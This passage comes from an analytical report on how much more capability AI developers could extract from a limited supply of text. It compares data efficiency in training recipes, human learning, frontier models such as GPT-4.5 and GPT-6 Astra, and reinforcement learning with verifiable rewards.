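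Karpathy's nanochat, a modern replacement for GPT-2, shows how quickly these effects add up. It cost $73 to train, nearly 600 times less than the roughly $43,000 it cost to train GPT-2 seven years earlier. Gundlach estimates that hardware became about 11 times cheaper per operation between GPT-2's chips and the H100 chips that nanochat uses. That leaves a factor of about 54, or 1.8-fold a year, for better data, faster software and better learning methods together. Nanochat also trained on educational web pages, which are well suited to the tests of knowledge and reasoning on which it matched GPT-2.

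The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest that fixes the corpus, the target loss and, roughly, the size of the model, is the closest historical measure of efficiency gains on unchanged text. Gundlach finds a gain of about 30-fold over a GPT-2-style starting point, or 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. Almost all of it came from using fewer operations. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Since N barely changes, fewer operations mostly mean fewer tokens, so the gain is also evidence of better data efficiency.

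| Evidence about training methods | Yearly gain | Time to gain 100 times | Time to gain 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public recipes, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.24 times | 21 years | 32 years |
| Core learning methods since 2018, by Byrnes's estimate | 1.3 times | 16 years | 24 years |
| NanoGPT speedrun, according to Gundlach | 1.6 times | 10 years | 15 years |

These times are far longer than the four to six years implied by the threefold rate. They might be too long for frontier models, because improvements that matter only at scale don't show up in small experiments. They could also be too short, because speedrun entrants tune their methods to one target, and the contest's founder has said that some of the tricks probably won't work on larger models. Entrants also never face a shortage of text, since they only compete to match an old model's loss as quickly as possible.

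Gundlach nonetheless thinks efficiency in both compute and data could improve by several more orders of magnitude before the contest reaches a limit, especially if entrants are allowed to change the architecture more radically. This is a judgement about improvements nobody has found yet, so the contest's past records can't confirm it.

### Nesov's cheap-model test

In 2024, Nesov estimated that published improvements since the original transformer had raised training efficiency between 5- and 20-fold, disputing another forum user's claim of well over a thousandfold. Nesov pointed to Meta's Llama 3 405B, a conventional model that took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If its design was already about five times as efficient as the original transformer, a thousandfold gain would leave another 200-fold. Someone could then match it with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, for about $300,000. Many teams could afford that,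 but none had such a model.

The objection was a good one at the time, but newer models have made it outdated. DeepSeek-V3 soon became the best open pre-trained model with about a tenth of Llama 3's compute, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. In September 2026, Magic matched DeepSeek's later V4-Pro with a run that used 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than Nesov's threshold, and cost about half a million dollars. Magic didn't test Llama 3, but V4-Pro is a successor to DeepSeek-V3, which had already beaten Llama 3, so the compute saving relative to Llama 3 is probably around 250-fold or more.

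The absence of a cheap model in 2024 showed that nobody had yet found and combined such large gains, but it didn't show that they were impossible. Likewise, nobody has yet built a model a hundred times more efficient than Magic's, but that is only weak evidence that one couldn't exist.

Magic's 50-fold figure overstates the gain from better training on unchanged text. V4-Pro is over-trained, and the corrected Chinchilla constants imply that a larger model trained on less text could have reached the same loss with about 2.6 times less compute. Adjusting for this reduces the gain to a factor of about 19. Magic also attributes its progress to tens of changes, including data curation, and doesn't say how much each one contributed. It concentrates on code and AI research and gives less priority to subjects such as local news and sport.

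Models with equal loss also performed differently after further training. After a short round of reinforcement learning, Magic's low-compute model solved 31 percent of a set of competition math problems, compared with 65 percent for V4-Pro. The comparison is unfair to Magic because DeepSeek presumably used far more reinforcement learning. A second model, trained with ten times as much compute, reached 72 percent and had a lower loss than any open model Magic tested, so the recipe can improve on earlier results as well as reproduce them with less compute.

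Magic doesn't disclose how much text it used, but its training compute limits the amount. Training on DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens with 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP would have allowed only 0.8 billion active parameters, so Magic's model almost certainly trained on far fewer tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would have trained on about 0.7 trillion. That would be a large saving in training tokens, but those tokens may be the best part of a much bigger collection. A developer who has already used the best text couldn't repeat the saving by filtering again.

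## Estimates from human learning and the limits of computation

We can't infer a ceiling from past efficiency gains, so people who expect large gains often point to human learners. A person reaches adulthood after hearing and reading about 200 million words, while the largest disclosed training sets contain around 40 trillion tokens. A learner that needs much less text is therefore possible, at least for the things people do well. But this doesn't show that a model could draw 100 to 1,000 times more from existing text, because people also learn from their senses, know fewer facts than a language model and use far more computation for each word. The research organisation Forethought estimates that AI software could become about twelve orders of magnitude more efficient, but this estimate is for compute efficiency and depends partly on better data.

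### The gap in words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that people hear and see an average of 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that makes about 210 million words by the age of 18. Patel estimates that frontier training sets contain tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, close to a million times as much. The disclosed figures give a smaller ratio of about 150,000, based on a training set of 40 trillion tokens and about 260 million tokens for 200 million words.

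That gap is still far larger than the savings in experiments on fixed text, or the 10 to 32 times required for a hundredfold to thousandfold gain in effective compute. Closing between a fifth and three tenths of it, measured in orders of magnitude, would be enough for that gain.

However, the comparison wrongly assumes that people and language models reach the same result. By 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token. Most of the experiments measure loss, and people can't be said to reach the same loss with less text because they never reach it. Models also remember far more facts. People are better at other things, such as learning an unfamiliar job or noticing that a plan has stopped working, but loss measures these poorly.

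Patel also gives examples about skills instead of text. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier experience count as training data. A person can also learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended work with one after training on millions of hours of demonstrations.

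### Evolution and the size of the genome

One explanation for the gap is that evolution has already done the equivalent of pre-training, so a child starts with much of what a language model must learn from text. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. Its roughly 3 billion base pairs take up 750 megabytes at two bits each (Patel's figure is 3 gigabytes), and only 1 to 2 percent of it codes for proteins. Frontier models take up terabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells, so the genome has less than a ten-thousandth of a bit for each one. Patel concludes that evolution found something more like the settings and loss functions of a training run, and that the brain learns its connections within a lifetime.

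This rules out inherited parameters, but people could still inherit a large advantage. The genome is much smaller than a frontier model but much larger than the text a person reads. At about one bit per character, 200 million words compress to roughly 140 megabytes, less than a fifth of the genome's size.

Even a modest amount of inherited information could help a learner substantially. If 100 megabytes of the program that the ideal learner in Solomonoff induction has to discover were built in, the upper bound on its total excess loss would fall by about 550 million nats. That is about 2 nats for each of the 260 million tokens, roughly the entire loss of a good language model. Nobody knows how much of the genome encodes useful assumptions about the world, but its size alone doesn't show that evolution contributed little.

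An inherited loss function could also be very short and still save a lot of experience. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has argued that evolution's most important contribution was a set of such functions. Curiosity is a plausible example. Agent57, a game-playing system that received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 Atari games in a benchmark, including Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so rare that a system acting at random learns almost nothing. Byrnes, by contrast, doubts that reward functions explain much of the human advantage and attributes most of it to a learning method that AI researchers haven't yet discovered.

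Patel adds that evolution can't explain why models still need so much data after pre-training. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but AI companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single skill. During reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times.

### What the senses contribute

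Children also see, hear and touch the things that words refer to. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun estimated how much visual data a four-year-old has received by multiplying 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes per second and 16,000 waking hours. He got about 1.15 petabytes, 57 times the 20 terabytes of text in a large training set at the time. Extending the estimate to age 12 gives about 4 petabytes.

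Two of its inputs are too high. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas by Koch and colleagues (2006) suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits per second, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps 20 percent to what the first one supplies. With a million fibres per eye and 200 million waking seconds by age 12, the corrected estimate is:

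1 million × 10 × 1.2 × 200 million ≈ 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

The child's eyes have supplied about 300 terabytes of data. That is about 15 times as much as forty trillion tokens of text, which contain 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits at roughly 4 bits per token. But counting bits exaggerates how much there is to learn, since most of what a child sees in one second was also visible the second before.

The size of the gap therefore depends on whether one counts all sensory data or only text. Patel estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory data by adulthood. Flapping Airplanes, a company trying to build more data-efficient models, allows for a few billion tokens of text by adulthood, according to startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*.

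| What one counts | Human total | Compared with 40 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read by adulthood | 260 million tokens | 150,000 times less |
| Text by adulthood, on a generous count | A few billion tokens | About 10,000 times less |
| All the senses by adulthood | Tens to hundreds of billions of tokens | Roughly 100 to 4,000 times less |
| Signals from the eyes by age 12 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits | 15 times more |

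Patel doubts that the sensory data matters much, because blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words. Byrnes makes the same argument and adds that a fair comparison with sighted people would include the images and video that frontier models train on.

How much this proves depends partly on how much information the other senses carry. Byrnes thinks, without having checked, that vision supplies more than 99 percent of sensory data. If so, someone born blind receives less information than a frontier text corpus contains. By another rough estimate, the other senses together carry about as much as vision, so a blind child would still receive more information than the corpus contains. In either case, blind children touch objects, move around, and hear and feel the results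 of their actions. Their development shows that people can learn without vision, but it doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

### What people already know when they start

Prior knowledge explains much of the gap when the comparison starts partway through a person's life. Dubey and colleagues (2018) measured its effect with a simple video game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids hazards and collects a key. They made versions that removed the clues people normally rely on. Some replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks or filled the background with textures that hid which surfaces could support the character. Others made similar things look different or turned the game on its side.

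Most of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers hid the main visual clues about objects all at once, people took over 20 minutes to finish instead of under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising the moves. The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning system on a smaller version. Removing most of these clues hardly affected the system because it had never used them. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike.

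The tenfold slowdown probably understates how much prior knowledge helped, since people could still rely on their understanding of space, cause and effect, and how to control a character. Tsividis and colleagues (2021) instead built assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals into a game-playing program, which then learned Atari-style games nearly as quickly as people do. The result shows how much such assumptions help, but because the program wasn't a neural network, it doesn't show whether ordinary training could instil them.

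Earlier experience explains more of the gap in the driving example than in the comparison of words. A teenager starts driving lessons with 16 years of experience that a new neural network lacks. But the 200 million words are counted from birth, so the total already includes any earlier words a person learned from. Only inherited knowledge, the senses or a different way of learning can explain the remaining difference.

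Pre-trained models benefit from prior knowledge too. A frontier model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example, or follow a new programming interface after reading its manual once. It does this without changing its parameters, but these examples don't show whether it can build deep new skills the same way.

### Learning from imagined experience

People may also learn more from each experience by replaying it and imagining alternatives. The nearest equivalent in AI is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions and then practises on those predictions.

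Such a model can greatly reduce the data needed to learn a game. AlphaStar, a 2019 system that played the strategy game StarCraft II without one, learned from about 18 years' worth of recorded human games and then about 13,300 years of play against itself. A person can become competitive in less than a year. EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues published in 2024, learned Atari games from about two hours of play each. Before every move it searches through possible actions and their predicted results, and it also reanalyzes old experience with its improved model to learn more from it.

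On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, EfficientZero V2 averaged 2.43 over 26 games, with a median of 1.29. It beat the human score on 15 games. In Crazy Climber it scored 112,000 points against the human's 36,000, but in Private Eye, a detective game with long searches and few rewards, it scored 100 against about 70,000. People did better than every system in the comparison on nine of the games, mostly those that require patient exploration. A network that starts with no knowledge can therefore learn some tasks from as little experience as a person, but so far only in small, closed environments.

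Dreamer 4 applies the idea to a richer environment. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,500 hours of recorded play in the building game Minecraft, and it then practised inside its own simulation of the game. Obtaining diamonds in Minecraft takes thousands of steps, and Dreamer 4 was the first system to do it without playing the real game during training. It did much better than earlier methods that used 100 times as much data.

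Byrnes argues that we can learn little from results like these about how people compare with current AI. AlphaZero, which plays chess and other board games, trained on 40 million games against itself. Later work showed that such a system could play nearly all of its games inside a learned model, but Byrnes still considers the 40 million figure important for understanding how it learns. A person replaying a memory or thinking through a chess game has mostly stopped attending to the world, so imagined experience replaces sensory experience and doesn't add to a lifetime's total.

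That objection matters less for a developer with plenty of compute and a fixed stock of text, and Byrnes agrees that repeating data or practising on imagined experience is useful in that situation. Imagined practice is easier to set up for a video game, which gives a clear score and follows rules that a network can learn. Nobody has built a predictive model of the world general enough to train a language model inside it. Current reinforcement learning for language models mostly runs real programs and checks real answers.

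Byrnes also thinks the driving example holds up when the comparison is fair. If current methods learned as people do, a developer could give a general learner the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos and books, add 30 hours of driving practice, and have a competent driver. That would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done, so Byrnes infers that no such method exists. One reply is that the resulting network would be too large for a car's computer. Tesla's computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each, and the brain has more than 3,000 times as many synapses. A network that small needs more data to compensate. But the limit applies only to the network in the car, and nobody has demonstrated the general learner in a data centre either.

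### The size of the brain

Larger models need less text to reach the same loss, so people may need less text than current models because the brain is, in effect, a much larger model. Patel estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, against the brain's 100 trillion synapses. The brain is 20 times larger if one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, but nobody knows how to convert between them. Patel rejects size as the main explanation because, under the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would need only modestly less text.

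The same formula gives an absurd result when applied directly to the brain. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) describes the brain as a learner with 10¹⁴ parameters that sees about 10⁹ data points, one per second for 30 years. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, this learner would have the same loss as a compute-optimal model with about 290 million parameters, a fifth the size of the largest GPT-2, trained on 7 billion tokens. Even if the brain saw 100 billion data points, the equivalent model would have about 34 billion parameters and be trained on 650 billion tokens, well short of Chinchilla.

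Either the Chinchilla formula fails for a learner with so little data per parameter, or the brain follows a different learning curve. The runs in that range that the formula failed to explain did worse than it predicted, which supports Patel's conclusion that people are on a different curve. Their results also mean that nobody can use the formula to work out what a model as large as the brain could learn from existing text.

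### Saving data usually costs compute

Most mechanisms that might explain human data efficiency require more computation for each piece of data. A larger network does more computation on every token, and a system that replays old experience or searches through simulated futures does more on every observation. The experiments with ensembles, repeated epochs and synthetic text fit this pattern.

The brain seems to use a lot of computation per word. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) puts human lifetime learning at 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 30 years (about a billion seconds), that is 10¹⁵ operations per second, or ten per synapse. Dividing the total by the 260 million tokens of language a person hears or reads gives about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per token. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10¹¹ operations per token to train V4-Pro, roughly 13,000 times fewer.

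The ratio is only a rough guide to how much compute copying the human approach might take, because much of the brain's computation has nothing to do with language. A model that used 4 × 10¹⁵ operations on each of 30 trillion tokens would need about 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 100 times the compute of GPT-6 Astra. If human-like learning requires that much, the limit on training would become compute instead of text.

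Learning from less data doesn't necessarily take more compute, though. A human lifetime of learning takes about a tenth of the compute that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, because people see so little data, so the brain may well use both data and compute more efficiently for the things it does well. Byrnes expects researchers to discover an algorithm with similar advantages, and guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. That guess is based mainly on an estimate of how much useful computation the brain does, not on the gap in data between people and AI models.

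*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes a more specific way to save both. Developers would train extremely large networks on small, diverse and carefully filtered datasets, with a very high learning rate. The aim is to "catapult" the network to a solution that generalises the way people do. Kim and colleagues found that their larger models needed strong weight decay to benefit from a fixed amount of text, but they didn't try anything close to this combination.

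### Forethought's estimate of the limit

Forethought uses the human figure to estimate how far AI software could improve before it reaches a limit. In March 2025 it assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ FLOP, because it expected training compute to grow by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of those operations were as useful as one in the brain, human learning would be 5 orders of magnitude more efficient. Forethought then added 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain, for a total of 9 to 15 and a midpoint of about 12, or a trillionfold.

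GPT-6 Astra used about 100 times less compute than assumed, which reduces the gap with human learning to three orders of magnitude. The total becomes 7 to 13 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 10.

Even the smaller gap depends on treating the model and the person as equally capable. Magic's low-compute model took less than a fifth of the human figure to train, so it would be more efficient than a person if it could do everything a person can. It can't, and there is no agreed measure of how much of the human figure its abilities are worth. Davidson and Houlden start from an AI that can automate AI research and assume that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP. They allow for this kind of uncertainty by putting the gap at 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, and their total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

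The additional 4 to 10 orders come from a list of ways in which a learner could improve on the brain.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Enough data for a learner as large as the brain | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Higher-quality data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
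| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 times |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The brain's physical constraints include slow signals and synapses that can respond only to what happens near them, while a computer can adjust every parameter in a network together. Copies of an AI could also coordinate better than people by sharing their internal states directly, without putting everything into words.

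Multiplying the lowest figures gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the highest gives 14. Davidson and Houlden lowered the top of the range to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap.

The first three rows don't help a developer with a fixed stock of text much, because they assume that the learner receives more or better data than a person does. Together they account for 2 to 8.5 of the 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. The first row is the weakest for this purpose. It applies the Chinchilla formula to the brain and arrives at a model that needs about 50,000 times less compute but seven times as much data, whereas a developer short of text needs to save data, even if that takes more compute. It also relies on the same formula that equates a brain with a fraction of GPT-2.

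Multiplying the other four rows gives a gain of between 80 and 300,000 times, which covers the claimed hundredfold to thousandfold gain and extends far above it. But these are gains in compute efficiency, and one of the rows, coordination between copies, isn't a way of learning from text. Without that row, the range is about 27 to 30,000 times. Davidson and Houlden do specify that they mean greater capability from the same training compute, not the same capability from less. That is at least the right direction for a claim about results that no one has yet reached.

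The numbers are largely guesses. Davidson has said they came from asking people how AI could improve on the brain and how large each gain might be, then having others review the results. One critic asked why the range for a better learning algorithm was 3 to 30 and not 300 or 3 million, since nothing in the paper rules those out. Davidson agreed that this part was especially poorly grounded and that the true uncertainty was probably wider than the paper's range, but thought another week of research and interviews could improve the estimates substantially.

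There is also reason to doubt the upper part of the range, because even a gain of six orders of magnitude would be far larger than any documented in machine learning. The largest example Davidson and Houlden found was a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. That is evidence of researchers' progress so far, but it doesn't establish the limit.

Physics gives a firmer limit, but for hardware rather than learning. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Forethought calculates that chips that erase information as they compute could perform at most about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. No one has derived a comparable limit on how many operations, or how many words, a learner needs to acquire a skill.

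### What the human example proves

Humans show that a physical system can learn to speak, reason and do research after encountering a few hundred million words, so these abilities don't inherently require trillions of tokens of text. This holds whether humans need less text because of evolution, their senses or a better learning rule, since developers could in principle build any of these into a machine.

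The claim about existing text depends heavily on which of those explanations is right. If people learn efficiently mainly because of rich sensory experience, a better method of learning from text wouldn't reproduce that efficiency, and developers would need video or robots. If the advantage comes from inherited assumptions, developers would have to discover them, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years, with each organism's life as a single trial. A better general learning rule would be the most useful explanation for developers who have only text, but it has the least direct evidence.

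The human example also covers only a small amount of data. Nobody has read 30 trillion tokens, so nobody knows how much a human-like learner would gain from the last 29 trillion. It might need 150,000 times less text than a current model to reach adult competence and then improve slowly, because most of the remaining text repeats what it already knows. Or it might keep finding connections that no individual has lived long enough to notice. The claim that existing text could yield 100 to 1,000 times more depends on which of these is true, and evidence from human learning can't settle that.

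The example also doesn't show when anyone will build such a learner. Byrnes takes the gap between people and machines as a sign that much better algorithms remain to be found, and worries about what will happen when someone finds them. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes it as a sign that human-level AI is far away, since nobody knows how to close the gap. The two views are compatible, because the evidence suggests that a large gain is possible but leaves its timing unknown.

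The startup Flapping Airplanes is betting that more data-efficient training methods will come soon. According to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*, the company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. It is considering new loss functions and a replacement for gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters. Its founders see the brain as a minimum for what AI can achieve, according to a 2026 podcast by Bellan, Korosec and colleagues, *This Sequoia-backed lab thinks the brain is 'the floor, not the ceiling'*.

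*AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion, four times its value in January. The company had no product and was about a year old or less. The size of the investment shows how valuable a solution would be, but it is weak evidence of how likely one is, because investors can profit from such bets even if most of them fail.

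Flapping Airplanes co-founder Aidan Smith suspects that data-efficient models may cost as much to run as current ones and could be larger, with the human brain as a precedent, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation* (2026). Stanciuc reports that the company has also been writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and that co-founder Asher Spector considers even 10 percent more performance per chip extremely valuable.

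## What frontier models show about training with limited data

OpenAI researchers said in a recorded conversation in April 2025 that data had begun to limit their best models more than compute did. They were discussing the training of GPT-4.5, then the company's largest model. Models have improved quickly since then, which is good evidence that a shortage of text doesn't stop AI from improving. But developers also added compute, expert-written data and practice on problems whose answers can be checked, so the progress is weak evidence of how much more the existing text could yield.

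### OpenAI's conversation about GPT-4.5

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed GPT-4.5 with three people who had worked on it: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning work, Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect, and Daniel Selsam, who works on data efficiency. Deciphr AI's notes on the conversation, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, include the remark "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce." Another speaker limited the point to some aspects of the data. The group also thought that transformers use data very productively but can gain only a limited depth of insight from it.

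According to *Inside OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Pre-Training* (2025), Selsam estimated that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient with language than models, or even more. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* puts the gap at about 100,000. Neither summary includes a calculation. The lower figure is close to the 150,000-fold gap found by counting the words a person hears and reads, so it may well be the same comparison, with the same weaknesses.

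The speakers expected data efficiency to improve through many small gains of 10 or 20 percent, as compute efficiency had. If the gains multiply, training on a tenth of the text would take about 13 gains of 20 percent or 24 of 10 percent, and closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about 63 or 121. The real numbers would probably be higher, because Gundlach and colleagues found that small improvements in compute efficiency overlap.

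One explanation in the conversation for why larger training runs keep helping is that the useful ideas in the world's data are sparse and their frequency follows a power law. Suppose the tenth most common idea in a body of text appears a tenth as often as the most common one, the hundredth appears a hundredth as often, and so on. A learner that needs only 100 examples of an idea would then learn ten times as many ideas from the same text as one that needs 1,000. The additional ideas are rare, so learning them barely lowers the average loss, though a specialist might value them highly.

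### Why pre-training stopped growing for a while

Many people took GPT-4.5 as a sign that bigger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) cited enormous costs, diminishing returns and a dwindling supply of good data. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever had already told a research conference that pre-training as we know it would end because there is only one internet (Bell, *The Pre-Training Wall and the Treadmill After It*).

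GPT-4.5 improved at answering factual questions, where more pre-training should help most. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5*, it correctly answered 62.5 percent of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, compared with 38.2 percent for GPT-4o and 47 percent for o1, a model trained to reason at length. It disappointed at coding, which was commercially more important. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

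OpenAI then probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, the first time a new GPT model had used less than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this mainly to new methods of training models to reason, which let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. Until late 2024, developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for the stages after it. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pre-training plus $2 million of the new reasoning training matches the performance of $200 million of pre-training plus $2 million of older post-training methods.

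Epoch AI thinks that applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments, time and practice data than OpenAI had, given the pressure from competitors to release something. Chips were also scarce. Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size expected from the trend in earlier GPT models, would have used about half of them for three months.

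Either cause could have produced the pause even with unlimited text. A shortage of text may still have contributed, and Epoch AI said the supply of good pre-training data was one of the things that could hold back later models. It still forecast that GPT-6 would use more compute than GPT-4.5, because the compute used for the new training was growing too fast to remain small. It cites one estimate that this compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1 percent of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months.

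The forecast was right. Bell quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describing a model code-named Spud as a new pre-trained base that drew on about two years of research. OpenAI released it as GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in September. Its estimated training compute was nearly twice that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI had listed as the largest known training run.

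Pre-training loss has kept falling too. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) concludes this from the losses OpenAI published for its models up to GPT-6.2 Astra. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls.

But these models may not have been very short of text. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run of GPT-6 Astra's size needs slightly more than half of the roughly 100 trillion unique tokens in Epoch's estimate. If Astra is a mixture-of-experts model that activates one parameter in eight, it needs about 137 trillion tokens, or less than one and a half passes through that text. Most repetition experiments suggest that repeating text this little barely harms performance.

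Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, expects text to run short from 2027. Nesov estimates that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and had enough text, while a model of 2028 would take 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and have 4.5 times less text than it could use. If text is short by a factor of s, Nesov's rule is to repeat it √s times and make the model √s times larger than it would otherwise be. The compute stays the same because the larger model trains on √s times fewer tokens in total, including repeats.

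For the 2028 model, that means about two epochs and twice the parameters. Nesov guesses that this model would have 30 times the effective compute of the 2026 model with enough text, and might have 20 times with the shortage. Losing a third of the gain would slow progress only slightly. By 2031 the shortage reaches 15-fold, requiring about four epochs and four times the parameters. These projections rest on uncertain estimates of today's runs. Nesov meant the figure of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to describe Anthropic's Mythos 5, among others, but it is more than four times Nesov's other 2026 guess for Anthropic's largest models.

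### Practice that turns compute into data

The training that made GPT-5 cheaper relies largely on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program grades the model's attempts at a problem and training makes the successful ones more likely. People supply the problem and the grading program, and the model uses compute to generate worked solutions that nobody had written before.

The amount of text a model must generate to get one correct solution depends on how often it succeeds. If each attempt has a probability p of being correct, one success takes 1/p attempts on average. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, a correct solution takes a million tokens if the model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, and 10 billion if it succeeds once in a million.

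In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning is very wasteful. He compares how much information a model can get from it and from pre-training. In pre-training, every token of text shows the model which of roughly 100,000 possible tokens came next. This provides at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model can predict most of the text. In reinforcement learning, the model may write thousands of tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded, and that result provides at most one bit.

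| Training | Tokens per result | Most information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, at the start | 1 | 16 bits |
| Pre-training, later on | 1 | About 3 bits |
| Practice on competition mathematics | More than 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| Practice on tasks that take people over an hour | About 1 million | 0.000001 bits |

The token count for mathematics comes from the published length of DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and the count for long tasks is Ord's guess. Ord concludes that the new training gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour. The loss is greater when a result is predictable. An attempt conveys a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. The general formula is:

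−p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

At a success rate of 10 percent this gives 0.47 bits, and at 1 percent it gives 0.08.

Ord points out several limits to the argument. The figures are upper bounds, and a model may learn much less from text than the text contains. A checker could also give partial credit, which would convey more than one bit. And bits differ in value, since knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment is less useful than knowing whether a program works.

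Epoch AI's estimate of the savings suggests that this last difference is large. If $2 million of the new training can replace $180 million of pre-training, each dollar spent on it replaced about $90 of pre-training, even though the new training supplied far fewer bits. That ratio applied only to the first small amounts of the new training. OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 show accuracy on a competition mathematics exam rising from about 26 to 88 percent as compute for reinforcement learning grew ten-thousandfold, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase.

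Ord's comparison also measures information per unit of compute, while a developer who is short of text cares about information per unit of human writing. Suppose a person writes a 100-token problem and the model attempts it 1,000 times. Marking each attempt right or wrong conveys up to 1,000 bits in total, or ten for every token the person wrote, compared with about three bits per token from pre-training on the same problem. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the model generates 100,000 times as many tokens as the problem contains. That is a lot of compute for a modest gain in information, but developers with more compute than text might accept it.

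Ord suspects that reinforcement learning teaches narrow tasks in depth, while pre-training improves a model in thousands of subjects that nobody was targeting. This fits Google DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems, in which training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Weights & Biases reports that OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-4.5, where teaching a model to reason better in one area didn't reliably help it in others.

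According to Lorica, reinforcement learning also accounts for much of the rise in overall capability score from GPT-4o to o3. Such scores summarise many benchmarks, so the gains aren't confined to a single test. But benchmarks cover the mathematics and coding that developers choose to train models on much better than they cover everything else people write about.

### Expert-written data and the four-month lag

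A model that almost never solves a problem needs demonstrations before practice can help it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that these demonstrations, and the compute used to produce more data from them, account for most recent progress. The data companies Mercor and Surge advertise for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write market research, and people to turn old documents into polished Word files. Patel says companies like these earn billions of dollars a year in total.

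If Patel is right, much of the capability that models gained in 2025 and 2026 came from knowledge that people supplied through new demonstrations, rather than from existing text. The small-scale experiment in Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) is evidence that data matters, since it attributed a larger compute saving to newer datasets than to newer model recipes. But it used public collections of pre-training text, so it doesn't measure the effect of privately commissioned demonstrations.

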